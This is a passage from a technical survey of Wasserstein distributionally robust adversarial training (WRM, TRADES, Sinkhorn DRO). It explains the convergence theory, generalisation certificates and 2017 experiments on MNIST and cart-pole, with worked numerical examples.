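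The first term shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, the usual rate for smooth non-convex problems, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many updates. A small average gradient means training has reached a nearly stationary point, which for a deep network may be far from the best weights. If the loss is convex in the weights, the method approaches the minimum at the same rate.

The second term does not depend on $T$, so training for longer does not reduce it. An input whose penalised loss is within $\delta$ of the peak lies at a squared distance of at most $2\delta/\mu$ from it, and the weight gradient there is off by at most $L_{\theta z}$ times the distance. Squaring this bound gives the term in the theorem. More ascent steps reduce this error, and quickly if $\mu$ is not too small.

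The theorem assumes the same smoothness constants for all weights and all inputs, which nobody can verify for a deep network. One can, however, compute the second derivatives of the penalised loss at each training example. For the main MNIST experiment, Sinha and colleagues set $\gamma$ to about 0.37, which is 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image, and found strong concavity for 98% of the training data with the trained weights. With half that penalty, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the data, and they acknowledge that for large adversarial budgets WRM "becomes a heuristic like other methods". Without strong concavity the algorithm still runs, but the ascent may stop at a local maximum below the global one, and the computed surrogate loss is then too low.

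### ReLU networks and the maximum norm

No penalty is large enough for a ReLU network, because the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and so its gradient has no finite Lipschitz constant $L$. Suppose the loss is $\max(0,z)$, with $\gamma=2$ and a data point at $z_0=-0.1$. Moving the point to 0.15 gives $0.15-2\times 0.0625=0.025$, which is better than the 0 from leaving it in place, but the gradient at $z_0$ is zero, so gradient ascent never moves it. The same happens to any data point less than $1/(4\gamma)$ below the kink, a region that shrinks as $\gamma$ grows but never disappears.

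The exponential linear unit (ELU) replaces the flat part with $e^z-1$. Its slope changes continuously, at a rate of at most 1, so $\gamma>1/2$ is enough. In the example, the slope at $-0.1$ is now about 0.9, and the ascent reaches the single peak at 0.15. Sinha and colleagues recommend ELUs or sigmoids for this reason. A smooth activation alone does not keep $L$ small, because doubling the first layer's weights quadruples the largest curvature with respect to the input, and the algorithm does not limit the weights.

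The NP-hardness lemma mentioned earlier shows that, for some choice of weights, finding the optimal attack on a ReLU network is NP-hard when the attacker may change each input coordinate within fixed limits. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. Unless P = NP, the lemma rules out a general guarantee for PGD on ReLU networks. It does not show that every trained ReLU network is hard to attack optimally, and it does not cover the penalised search.

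Smooth activations don't help if the transport cost is the squared maximum norm, the natural choice against attacks that cap the change in each pixel. Suppose the adversary has changed one pixel by 1. Changing a second pixel by any amount between −1 and 1 doesn't affect the maximum, so the penalty stays the same. The penalty therefore adds no curvature in that direction, and if the loss curves upwards there, a larger $\gamma$ cannot cancel that curvature. Plain gradient ascent also works badly, because at each step the penalty acts only on the pixel or pixels with the largest change.

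For this cost, Sinha and colleagues offer a heuristic proximal algorithm that alternates between two operations. It first takes an ascent step of size $s$ on the loss alone. It then cuts every change larger than $\beta$ down to $\beta$, choosing $\beta$ so that the total amount removed equals $2\gamma s\beta$. If three pixels have changed by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and $2\gamma s=1$, then $\beta$ is 0.267. The first two changes shrink to 0.267, the third stays at 0.1, and the amount removed is $0.233+0.033\approx0.267$, which equals $2\gamma s\beta$. Sorting the changes by size is enough to find $\beta$, so the step takes little compute, but Theorem 2 does not apply to it.

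### A soft transport cost

By 2022 the strongest adversarial training methods used losses that WRM could not express. TRADES, for example, adds to the ordinary cross-entropy a term that compares the network's output on the attacked image with its output on the original:

$$\mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(h_\theta(x')\,\|\,h_\theta(x)\big).$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the weight of robustness relative to accuracy. MART, a method related to TRADES, gives the comparison more weight on images the network classifies with low confidence. The loss in WRM depends only on the moved point, so it does not compare that point with the original.

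Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) solve this in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* by including the image twice in each data point, as $(x,x,y)$. Changing the second copy or the label has infinite transport cost, so the adversary can move only the first copy, but the loss can use both. PGD training, TRADES and MART then differ only in the loss function, and all three have a distributional version.

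Bui and colleagues recover the original methods by using a transport cost equal to the distance up to $\varepsilon$ and infinite beyond it. The constrained dual with budget $\varepsilon$ then reduces to the pointwise maximum. Every permitted move has a transport cost of at most $\varepsilon$, so for any penalty $\gamma$ the term $\gamma\varepsilon$ is at least $\gamma$ times that cost, and the dual value is never below the pointwise maximum. The two become equal as $\gamma$ goes to zero.

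For training they soften this wall. A distance $d$ above $\varepsilon$ costs

$$\varepsilon+\frac{d-\varepsilon}{\tau},$$

so with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, a move of length 1.2 costs 3. The smaller $\tau$ is, the closer the cost comes to the hard limit.

Their program also learns the penalty, which WRM fixes in advance. For each batch it attacks the images at the current $\gamma$, then sets

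$$\gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\eta_\gamma\Big(\varepsilon-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\hat c(x_i^{\rm adv},x_i)\Big),$$

where $\hat c$ is the softened cost, and finally updates the weights on the attacked images. The penalty falls if the batch has spent less than its average budget and rises if it has spent more. All images share this one penalty, unlike the separate allowances of Staib and Jegelka. Within the attack, each step follows the sign of the loss gradient and then pulls the image back in proportion to $\gamma$. Bui and colleagues separated the two movements because on MNIST the gradient of the cost was about 600 times as large as that of the loss, and in a joint step it would have dragged every attack back to its starting point.

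It is less clear that the learned penalty works as intended. According to the appendix, $\gamma$ drifts to 0 because the average distance stays below $\varepsilon$. At zero, there is no penalty for changing the images further, and since the program never projects them back, only the number and size of the steps limit the attack. Yet the paper also reports that by the end of training on CIFAR-10, the average perturbation in the maximum norm was 0.034, above the budget of 0.031, which should have increased $\gamma$. No pixel had changed by more than $1.1\varepsilon$, so something was still limiting the attack.

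Bui and colleagues give no convergence theorem, but their method improved robustness somewhat. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, with a large network, it gained 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points over the corresponding standard methods against AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks.

### Adding entropy to the transport plan

Bui and colleagues still have to search for a maximum at every image. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replace the maximum with an average. They measure distance between distributions by

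$$W_{c,\kappa}(Q,P)=\inf_M\big\{\mathbb{E}_M[c(Z,Z_0)]+\kappa\,H(M)\big\},$$

where $H(M)$ is the KL divergence of the transport plan from one that ignores where the mass started and scatters it according to a fixed reference measure $\nu$. This is the Sinkhorn distance, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the entropy term. If $\nu$ is spread continuously over the space, a plan that sends a data point to a single destination has infinite $H$, so the adversary has to turn every point into a cloud.

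The duality argument carries over, with a soft maximum in place of the surrogate loss:

$$\gamma\kappa\,\log\int \exp\!\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)}{\gamma\kappa}\Big)\,d\nu(z).$$

When $\kappa$ is small, the largest value of $\ell-\gamma c$ dominates the integral, and in the limit the formula reduces to the ordinary surrogate loss. The exponential inside the integral, suitably scaled, is the density of the cloud. In the one-number example with $\gamma=2$ and $\kappa=0.06$, the Sinkhorn adversary spreads the point into a bell curve centred at 4/3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The WRM adversary would move the whole point to 4/3. Wang and colleagues see this spreading as an advantage in its own right. For a training set of $n$ examples, some worst-case distribution in a Wasserstein ball is supported on at most $n+1$ points, and they doubt that real data ever look like that.

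Computing the integral requires no ascent. With the squared distance, the factor $\exp(-\|z-z_0\|^2/\kappa)$ is a Gaussian centred on the data point $z_0$, so the program can add Gaussian noise to $z_0$ many times and average $\exp(\ell/(\gamma\kappa))$ over the noisy copies. Taking the logarithm of this average gives an estimate that is slightly too low on average. Wang and colleagues control the error by combining estimates from groups of 1, 2, 4 and more samples, drawing the large groups only rarely. Their method needs on the order of $\delta^{-2}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, to get within $\delta$ of the optimum, compared with $\delta^{-3}$ for a simple average.

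These rates hold for a bounded loss that is convex and Lipschitz in the weights, with no condition on its curvature in the input. They do not cover deep networks, whose losses are not convex in the weights. WRM allows non-convexity in the weights but needs the loss to be smooth in the input.

High-dimensional inputs probably cause more trouble in practice, because the samples are random noise, which seldom points in the direction that hurts a classifier. If the centre of the cloud lies five standard deviations from the data point, only about one noisy copy in 3.5 million gets that far in the right direction.

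Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, uses the gradient to guide the samples. The method is Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with fresh Gaussian noise $\xi$ at every step. With half the squared distance as the cost, a step of size $s$ is

$$z\leftarrow z+s\Big(\frac{\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z)}{\gamma}-(z-z_0)\Big)+\sqrt{2s\kappa}\;\xi.$$

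When $\kappa=0$, there is no noise and this is the inner loop of WRM. With noise, the point can leave a minor peak, and after enough steps its distribution is close to the cloud's.

Wang replaces strong concavity, which places a condition on $\gamma$, with a log-Sobolev inequality. Under this inequality, the random walk approaches its target distribution exponentially fast even if there are several peaks. Any bounded loss satisfies it when the cost is quadratic. But the guaranteed speed generally falls exponentially with the range of the loss divided by $\gamma\kappa$, so it may be very slow when the penalty is weak and there is little entropy.

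Wang's basic algorithm runs a long inner loop before each update and needs on the order of $r^{-6}$ gradient evaluations to reduce the gradient of the objective to size $r$. A second version keeps the sampled points between rounds and moves them by a single Langevin step whenever their training example comes up. It needs $r^{-4}$ iterations, the same order as the number of weight updates in Theorem 2. The proof assumes infinitely many samples, but Wang observed convergence with a finite number.

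Without the entropy term, recent theory often assumes that the loss has a special structure. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning* (2026) covers data that arrive one round at a time, and assumes the loss is the maximum of finitely many pieces, each convex in the decision and concave in the data. The losses of deep networks do not generally have this form. *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex-nonconcave minEmax problems* (2025) uses smoothing to handle losses that are neither convex in the decision nor concave in the data, and applies it to Wasserstein problems.

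## What the certificates guarantee and what they leave out

WRM trains against an adversary that starts from the training set, but the images a classifier receives in use come from the true distribution $P_0$. Sinha and colleagues therefore provide a certificate, an upper bound on the worst-case risk around $P_0$ that is computable from the training data, up to a statistical error.

### The bound and its terms

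Their Theorem 3 assumes that the absolute value of the loss never exceeds some number $M$. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ over the draw of the training set,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\epsilon_n(t)$$

for all weights $\theta$, radii $\rho$ and penalties $\gamma$ at once. The term $\gamma\rho$ is the penalty for using the whole transport budget. The sum is the average surrogate loss, which WRM minimises during training. The statistical error $\epsilon_n(t)$ allows for an unrepresentative training set, and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

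The proof starts from the constrained duality with $P_0$ at the centre of the ball, which bounds the worst-case risk by $\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma]$. It then replaces the expected surrogate loss with the training average. This is easy for a network fixed in advance, because changing one training example changes the average by at most $2M/n$. But the trained weights depend on the examples, so the bound has to hold for every network that training could have produced. Sinha and colleagues measure the variety of these networks by a covering number, which is the size of the smallest list of networks such that every network has a listed one whose loss is within $u$ of its own at every input.

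The adversary does not make the list longer. If the losses of two networks differ by at most $u$ at every input, so do their surrogate losses, since the penalty for a move is the same for both. Requiring this at every input is stricter than in ERM, where two networks count as similar if they agree where the data lie, because an adversary can move images to places where no data lie.

The proof as written assumes a fixed penalty $\gamma$, but a user would like to pick the best one for each radius after seeing the data. Lee and Raginsky prove a version that allows this, with $(\gamma+1)\rho$ in place of $\gamma\rho$ and an extra error term of $M\sqrt{\log(\gamma+1)/n}$.

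### The achieved radius

Plotted against the radius, the worst-case risk around the training set forms a curve. Without the statistical error, the certificate is the line with slope $\gamma$ that is tangent to this curve at the achieved radius $\hat\rho$.

In the one-number example with $\gamma=2$, the adversary moves the point from 1 to 4/3, so the achieved radius is $\hat\rho=(1/3)^2=1/9$. The surrogate loss of 2/3 and the penalty $\gamma\hat\rho=2/9$ add up to 8/9, the loss at 4/3. At other radii, the certificate line $2/3+2\rho$ lies above the true worst-case risk, $(1+\sqrt\rho)^2/2$. At $\rho=1$, the line gives 2.67, while the true value is 2. Recomputing the surrogate loss with $\gamma=1$ gives the line $1+\rho$, which is exact at that radius.

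The achieved radius is measured on the training set and might be much larger or smaller on new images. Theorem 4 limits this difference when the loss is smooth and the penalty is above the threshold for strong concavity. With high probability, the average transport cost on the training set differs from its expected value under $P_0$ by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of weights, and this again holds for all weights at once. The proof checks only a fine grid of weight vectors, which is enough because the adversary's best move changes gradually with the weights. Near the threshold, the best move can change quickly, so the grid has to be much finer.

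For a loss between 0 and $M$, the size of the error is also proportional to $M/\gamma$. No move has a transport cost above $M/\gamma$, because the penalty would then exceed anything the adversary could gain in loss. The theorem also implies that on a large enough training set, the achieved radius is positive as long as the loss depends on the input. But the theorem compares only distances, so a network could pass this comparison and still have a much higher loss on new images than on its training images.

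### Certifying a test set

The duality result holds for any distribution, so the ball can also surround a test set. For $m$ test examples, Sinha and colleagues write

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\;\sup_{z:\,c(z,z_i)\le\rho}\ell(\theta;z)\;\le\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\hat P_{\rm test})\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i).$$

The left side is the average loss under a pointwise attack that may move every image by a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt\rho$. The right side has no covering number or statistical error term because the bound applies only to these particular images and their labels.

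A test set can also support a claim about $P_0$, with a modest added error, if the developers fix the weights and $\gamma$ before they look at it. The surrogate losses are then independent draws between 0 and $M$, and Hoeffding's inequality gives an added error of $M\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2m)}$, where $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. With $m=10{,}000$ test images, $M=10$ and $\delta=0.01$, the error is 0.15, regardless of how many weights the network has.

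### From average loss to error rate

A certificate limits only the average loss, so a worst-case risk of 0.1 is compatible with 100 images out of 10,000 having a loss of 10 each. The certificate does not identify those images.

With the cross-entropy loss, a certificate still limits the error rate. When a network misclassifies an image, some wrong label has at least as high a probability as the correct one. The correct label therefore has a probability of at most 1/2, and the loss is at least $\log 2\approx0.693$. Since the loss is never negative, every distribution $P$ in the ball satisfies

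$$P(\text{error})\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]}{\log 2}.$$

A certificate of 0.1 thus limits the error rate to 14.4%, and one above 0.693 gives no information about errors. The conversion is crude. A network that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 makes no mistakes, but its loss of 0.105 only guarantees an error rate below 15.2%. Farnia and colleagues therefore object that Sinha and colleagues' guarantee is about a quantity other than the error rate.

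The statistical error of 0.15 from the test-set example would add 22 percentage points to the bound. Capping the loss at $\log 2$ reduces this to 1.5 points, because $M$ is then 0.693 and each misclassified image still counts as a full error. The cap does not create new local maxima in the adversary's search, since the minimum of two concave functions is concave.

Individual surrogate losses carry more information than their average. By definition, no replacement $z$ for an image $z_0$ can have a loss above $\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)+\gamma\|z-z_0\|_2^2$, and if this bound is below $\log 2$, the network classifies $z$ correctly. For example, if an MNIST image has a surrogate loss of 0.1 at $\gamma=0.37$, roughly the penalty in the main experiment, no change with a Euclidean length below $\sqrt{0.593/0.37}\approx1.27$ can make the network misclassify it. For comparison, the average MNIST image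 has a Euclidean length of 9.2.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, gives certificates for single inputs without any condition on the network's smoothness. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image many times and outputs the network's most frequent label. If the network assigns this label to a noisy copy with probability $p>1/2$, the output cannot change within a Euclidean distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the distance is 1.16. This method needs neither the true label nor a search for the worst input, but estimating $p$ can take thousands of runs of the network per image. The certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the original network. Such distances can also limit a Wasserstein adversary, because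 changing an image's label has a transport cost of at least the square of the certified distance. The greedy calculation from the four-image example then bounds the error rate.

### When the search misses the maximum

If gradient ascent stops at a lower peak, the computed surrogate loss is too low, and the certificate may not be an upper bound. Sinha and colleagues check second derivatives only at the training points, and strong concavity there does not exclude a higher peak further away. For example, suppose the loss is $1/(1+e^{-20(z-1)})$, which rises steeply from about 0 to about 1 around $z=1$, with $\gamma=0.5$ and a data point at 0. The penalised loss is strongly concave at 0 and its slope there is almost zero, so gradient ascent barely moves and gives a surrogate loss of about 0. At $z=1.14$, the loss is 0.943 and the penalty is 0.650, which gives a surrogate loss of 0.293. The computed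 certificate at $\rho=1.3$ is therefore 0.65, although the adversary can reach a loss of 0.943.

One could assign the largest possible loss to the 2% of MNIST training images that failed the check. But if that loss is 10, these images alone would add 0.2 to the certificate, which would still rely on a local check for the other 98%.

A proof needs an upper limit on the curvature of the loss at every input. Farnia and colleagues give one for networks whose activations have slope and curvature of at most 1, with similar limits on the training loss. If $\|W_i\|_2$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$, the most by which the layer can stretch its input, the Lipschitz constant of the input gradient is at most

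$$\bar L=\Big(\prod_{i}\|W_i\|_2\Big)\sum_{i}\prod_{j\le i}\|W_j\|_2 .$$

With the squared Euclidean cost, $\gamma>\bar L/2$ then guarantees a single peak everywhere. For four layers with spectral norms of 2, $\bar L$ is 480, so $\gamma$ has to exceed 240. With norms of 1, $\gamma$ has to exceed 2, still more than five times the penalty in the MNIST experiment. Norms of 0.5 would lower the threshold to 0.03, but the scores of two images could then differ by at most a sixteenth of the distance between them. Two MNIST images of average length are at most about 18 apart, so their scores would differ by at most 1.2, too little for confident predictions. A real network's curvature may be far below $\bar L$, but this formula cannot be used to show that.

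### How large the statistical error is

Sinha and colleagues concede that the covering numbers may make their bounds too large for security-critical uses. If the loss is Lipschitz in the weights, $\epsilon_n(t)$ grows like $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $n$ the number of training examples. For a network with a million weights trained on the 60,000 images of MNIST, $\sqrt{d/n}\approx4.1$ before any constants, while assigning equal probability to all ten labels gives a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3. Their plots of the certificate against measured losses omit $\epsilon_n(t)$.

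A tighter calculation would not fully solve this problem. Farnia and colleagues gave the images in CIFAR-10 random labels and found that WRM only slightly slowed AlexNet, an older image classifier, in fitting them. No classifier can have an expected loss below $\log 10\approx2.3$ on new random labels from ten classes. So if WRM brings the average surrogate loss on the randomly labelled training images close to zero, the statistical error in Theorem 3 must be about 2.3 or more. The error term does not depend on the labels, so it is just as large when they are correct.

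A useful bound therefore has to distinguish between networks of the same architecture. Farnia and colleagues do this with the spectral norms of the weight matrices. Their theorem for WRM bounds the error rate on attacked new images by the sum of two terms. The first is the share of attacked training images that the network gets wrong or gets right by only a small margin. The second grows with the product of the spectral norms, and also as $\bar L$ approaches $2\gamma$. The theorem bounds the error rate directly, so the division by $\log 2$ is unnecessary.

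The bound still depends on the number of layers $k$ and the width $h$ through a factor $k^2h\log(kh)$. With four layers of 512 units, this factor is about 62,000. The formula divides it by the number of training images, which is smaller than that for MNIST. The bound is informative only if the spectral norms are small compared with the margins. It was more useful as a guide to training, where limiting the spectral norms raised AlexNet's accuracy on WRM-attacked CIFAR-10 test images by 4 percentage points.

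In *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zeng and Lam (2021) remove the covering number. They compare the ordinary risk of the robustly trained model with that of the best available model $f^*$. If the ball around the training set contains $P_0$, the trained model's true risk is at most its worst-case risk. Training minimises worst-case risk, so this is in turn at most the worst-case risk of $f^*$. Only the loss of $f^*$ matters, so the bound does not depend on the variety of other models. But a Wasserstein ball has to be very large to contain $P_0$.

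### How large the ball has to be

Statisticians often choose a radius just large enough to protect against sampling error, so it can shrink as the training set grows, whereas an attacker's budget stays the same. If the ball around the training set contains $P_0$, the worst-case risk over the ball is an upper bound on the true risk, with no error term.

In this part of the literature, the radius $r$ is usually a distance, so $r=\sqrt\rho$ for the squared cost. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) recounts that the first guarantees needed a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$ to contain $P_0$, where $d$ is now the dimension of the data. With the 784 pixels of MNIST, halving the radius would take $2^{784}$ times as many images. This rate is essentially the best possible for containing $P_0$, but the tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*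 (2019) points out that containment is sufficient but not necessary for the worst-case risk to be an upper bound on the true risk.

Gao proves that a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ is enough under suitable conditions, up to logarithmic factors and a remaining error of order $1/n$. The reason is that a small ball acts like a penalty on how strongly the loss varies. For the squared cost and a smooth loss,

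$$\text{worst-case risk}=\text{average loss}+r\,\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z_i)\|^2\Big)^{1/2}+O(r^2).$$

Sampling error also tends to be small for a loss that varies little, so a small multiple of the gradient norm can cover it.

Without the last term, the formula gives an easily computed estimate of the worst-case risk, but not a certificate, because the estimate can be too low. In the one-number example, the gradient at 1 is 1, so the estimate at $r=1/3$ is $1/2+1/3\approx 0.833$, below the true value of about 0.889. A bound based on the Lipschitz constant never underestimates the worst-case risk, but it is often loose. Here it is infinite because the slope of $z^2/2$ is unbounded.

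*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) avoids both problems. For each distance, Chu finds the largest increase in loss that moving any one training point up to that distance can cause, plots it against the squared distance, and draws the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. The average loss plus the curve's height at $\rho$ is an upper bound on the worst-case risk. Because the curve is concave, the adversary cannot exceed this bound by dividing its budget unevenly among the training points.

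In the one-number example the curve is $\sqrt\rho+\rho/2$, and the bound is exact at every radius. With many training points the bound can be loose, because the most vulnerable point determines the curve for all of them. Finding the largest increase is also as hard as finding any other worst-case attack, so for deep networks Chu replaces it with a cruder score computed layer by layer.

### Exact bounds for larger radii

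Gao's result requires the radius to shrink as the training set grows, so it does not describe a fixed attacker. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, allow a fixed radius and also remove the remaining error. With high probability, the worst-case risk around the training set bounds the expected loss under every distribution $Q$ with

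$$W_2^2(P_0,Q)\le r(r-r_n),$$

where $W_2^2$ is based on half the squared distance and $r_n$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$. If $r_n$ is 0.1, for instance, a radius of 0.5 around the training set covers a radius of $\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.447$ around $P_0$.

The sampling error thus has the effect of slightly reducing the radius. Similarly, an error of $\epsilon_n$ in Theorem 3 has the same effect as adding $\epsilon_n/\gamma$ to $\rho$. This added term is large when $\gamma$ is small, so most of the proof by Azizian and colleagues goes into showing that the best penalty cannot be too close to zero.

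This fails beyond a critical radius, where the adversary can move all the data to the points where at least one model's loss is highest. The worst-case risk of that model is then its maximum loss, regardless of the data. The main theorem covers radii from order $1/\sqrt n$ up to slightly less than half the critical radius.

The theorem applies to networks with smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent, if the weights and inputs are bounded. It does not quite cover WRM in its usual form, because the losses have to be twice differentiable and the second derivative of an ELU jumps at zero. The proofs also rely on the squared Euclidean cost and do not extend directly to an infinite cost for changing labels. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) drops the restrictive assumptions on the cost and on the class of models. But constants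 that depend on the class of models can still make the smallest permitted radius large for a deep network.

### A fixed attacker and an adversary who reweights

A different kind of guarantee compares the trained model with the most robust model that the same architecture could provide. For losses with Lipschitz constant $L$, Lee and Raginsky bound the difference between their worst-case risks by several terms of order $1/\sqrt n$. With the squared cost, one of them is

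$$\frac{48\,L\,D^2}{r\sqrt n},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two inputs. It grows as the attacker gets weaker, although the problem then approaches ordinary ERM and should get easier. For MNIST, $D$ is 28, and with $L=1$ and $r=1$ this term alone is about 154. A lemma in the same proof is more useful in practice. The best penalty for a given radius is at most $L/r$, which gives a range to search for users who, like Staib and Jegelka, miss a rule for choosing $\gamma$.

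*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, March 2026) proves bounds that do not depend on the radius. The bounds also cover costs that are zero up to a distance $\delta$ and then rise steeply, a softened limit similar to the one Bui and colleagues use. They still contain the covering number of the networks, but the search over penalties adds little to it. If the cost rises as the $q$-th power of the distance beyond $\delta$, the search adds an amount comparable to the effect of $q$ additional weights, and with a hard limit at $\delta$ it adds nothing.

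Birrell and Shen also treat an adversary who can change the weights of the training examples before moving them. They measure the distance from $P_0$ to $Q$ by

$$\inf_{\eta}\,\{D_f(\eta\,\|\,P_0)+W_c(\eta,Q)\},$$

where $\eta$ is the reweighted distribution and $D_f$ an f-divergence. With the KL divergence, the dual has $\gamma\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\phi_\gamma/\gamma}]$ in place of the average surrogate loss, so the most vulnerable examples count for more. For two images with surrogate losses of 0.1 and 1, and $\gamma=0.5$, this gives 0.73 instead of the average of 0.55.

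Unlike the WRM adversary, this adversary can make a class more common by reweighting examples. The guarantee also requires enough examples of every class. Its failure probability includes a term $e^{-2n(p_y-p_0)^2}$ for each class $y$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $p_y$ is the frequency of the class, and $p_0$ is a constant below the frequency of the rarest class. If the rarest class makes up 1% of the data and $p_0$ is half of that, its term falls below 0.01 only with more than 92,000 training examples.

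## How the trained classifiers hold up under attack

The proofs behind WRM cover small changes to the input, and the certificates are loose for networks of realistic size. The trained classifiers' resistance to attack therefore has to be measured mostly by experiment. The first experiments date from 2017, and later ones used larger networks, images that are harder to classify, and stronger attacks.

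### The experiments of 2017

Sinha and colleagues began with an artificial two-dimensional problem, where the boundary between the classes can be drawn. They sampled points from a standard Gaussian and labelled each by whether its distance from the origin was above or below $\sqrt2$. They then deleted every point at a distance between 1.09 and 1.84, leaving an empty ring between the classes. The networks had two hidden layers, of four and two units, with either ReLUs or ELUs. For WRM they set $\gamma=2$, which was large enough to make the penalised loss strongly concave over the training data when the network used ELUs. They compared WRM with ERM and with training on fast-gradient attacks, whose size they matched to WRM's achieved radius.

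Any closed curve inside the ring classifies all the data correctly, but the curve's position affects how robust the classifier is. About 70% of the points belong to the inner class, and at the edges of the ring the inner points are about 1.8 times as dense, per unit of radius, as the outer ones. An adversary therefore gains more by pushing inner points outwards than by pulling outer points in, so the best defence is a boundary closer to the outer edge.

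WRM moved the boundary outwards with both activations. The boundary was symmetric around the origin with ELUs but remained lopsided with ReLUs, as expected from the theory. ERM and fast-gradient training also produced lopsided boundaries.

The main MNIST experiment used a network with three convolutional layers with ELUs, followed by a fully connected layer. The penalty was about 0.37, as described earlier, and every method classified at least 99% of the unaltered test images correctly. Sinha and colleagues then attacked the networks with PGD, the fast gradient method and an iterated version of it, and plotted the error rates against the attack size. Every form of adversarial training beat ERM, and WRM had the lowest error rates. WRM also had the lowest error rates when the attacks used the maximum norm, although it was trained with the Euclidean cost.

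They also ran the penalised attack on the test images at many penalties and recorded how far the images moved. The average squared distance differed by orders of magnitude between training methods, and it was smallest for WRM at almost every penalty. A short distance means the loss is nearly flat around the image.

A flat loss may mean that the network's output is stable, but it may also mean that the gradient is too weak to guide an attack towards a damaging change further away, as in the steep example of the previous section. All the attacks on MNIST followed gradients, so they would have failed in either case. AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients, only appeared in 2020.

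Attacked images of digits provide some evidence for the first explanation. Sinha and colleagues took an image of an 8 and lowered the penalty until each network misclassified the attacked copy. The network trained with PGD predicted 0, and the one trained with the iterated fast gradient method predicted 2. The WRM network predicted 3, and its altered image looked like a plausible 3. Other digits gave similar results, more consistently for WRM than for the other methods. This suggests that the WRM network's gradients follow the shapes of digits, although the evidence is a visual judgement of a handful of images.

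### Larger attacks and a different norm

WRM's advantage depended on a small perturbation budget during training. At half the penalty, where strong concavity fails more often, the differences between the methods were much less clear. In separate experiments, Sinha and colleagues trained WRM at many penalties and attacked all the resulting networks with the same adversary. Each further reduction in the penalty added less robustness than the one before.

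WRM's clearest losses came in a comparison with methods trained in the maximum norm. Sinha and colleagues set the training budget for these methods by averaging the largest pixel change in each of WRM's attacked training images. WRM matched the other methods when this budget was small. When it was large, WRM did better on unaltered images and under small attacks in either norm, but worse under large attacks, especially in the maximum norm.

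The conversion between norms probably explains part of this pattern. A Euclidean adversary concentrates on a few influential pixels. Suppose it changes four pixels by 0.5 each, a Euclidean length of 1. The converted budget then allows a change of 0.5 in every pixel. Changing all 784 pixels by that much gives a Euclidean length of 14, more than that of the average MNIST image. The competitors therefore trained against much larger changes than WRM did. Such training should help against large attacks and somewhat reduce accuracy on clean images, regardless of which method is better. When Sinha and colleagues gave WRM the maximum-norm cost as well, using their heuristic proximal algorithm, they saw similar trends.

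They argue that large attacks in the maximum norm are of limited interest because they can make an image unrecognisable to people too. That is reasonable for MNIST at the upper end of the range. But some users need protection against moderately large changes, and for these WRM has no guarantee and, in these tests, no advantage.

### Balancing a pole under changed physics

WRM made its largest measured gains in the last experiment of the 2017 paper, which used a control task instead of images. An agent learned to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. It used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. In the robust version, an adversary replaced the next state in the simulation with a worse one nearby, subject to the usual penalty of $\gamma$ times the transport cost.

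After training, Sinha and colleagues changed the pole's mass or length by a factor of two, or gravity by a factor of five. An episode ended after 400 steps or when the pole fell too far. In the original environment and the easier variants, both agents lasted for nearly the full 400 steps. With a heavy pole, the ordinary agent averaged 150 steps and the robust agent 334. The averages were 245 and 400 with a short pole, and 190 and 399 with strong gravity.

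These changes test how the agent handles a shift in conditions rather than an attack, since no one designed them to hurt it. The comparison also lacks a second robust method, because the achieved radius keeps changing as the agent changes its behaviour, and Sinha and colleagues saw no well-defined attack size $\varepsilon$ that would have allowed a fair comparison with fast-gradient training.

### Attacking published networks with a shared budget

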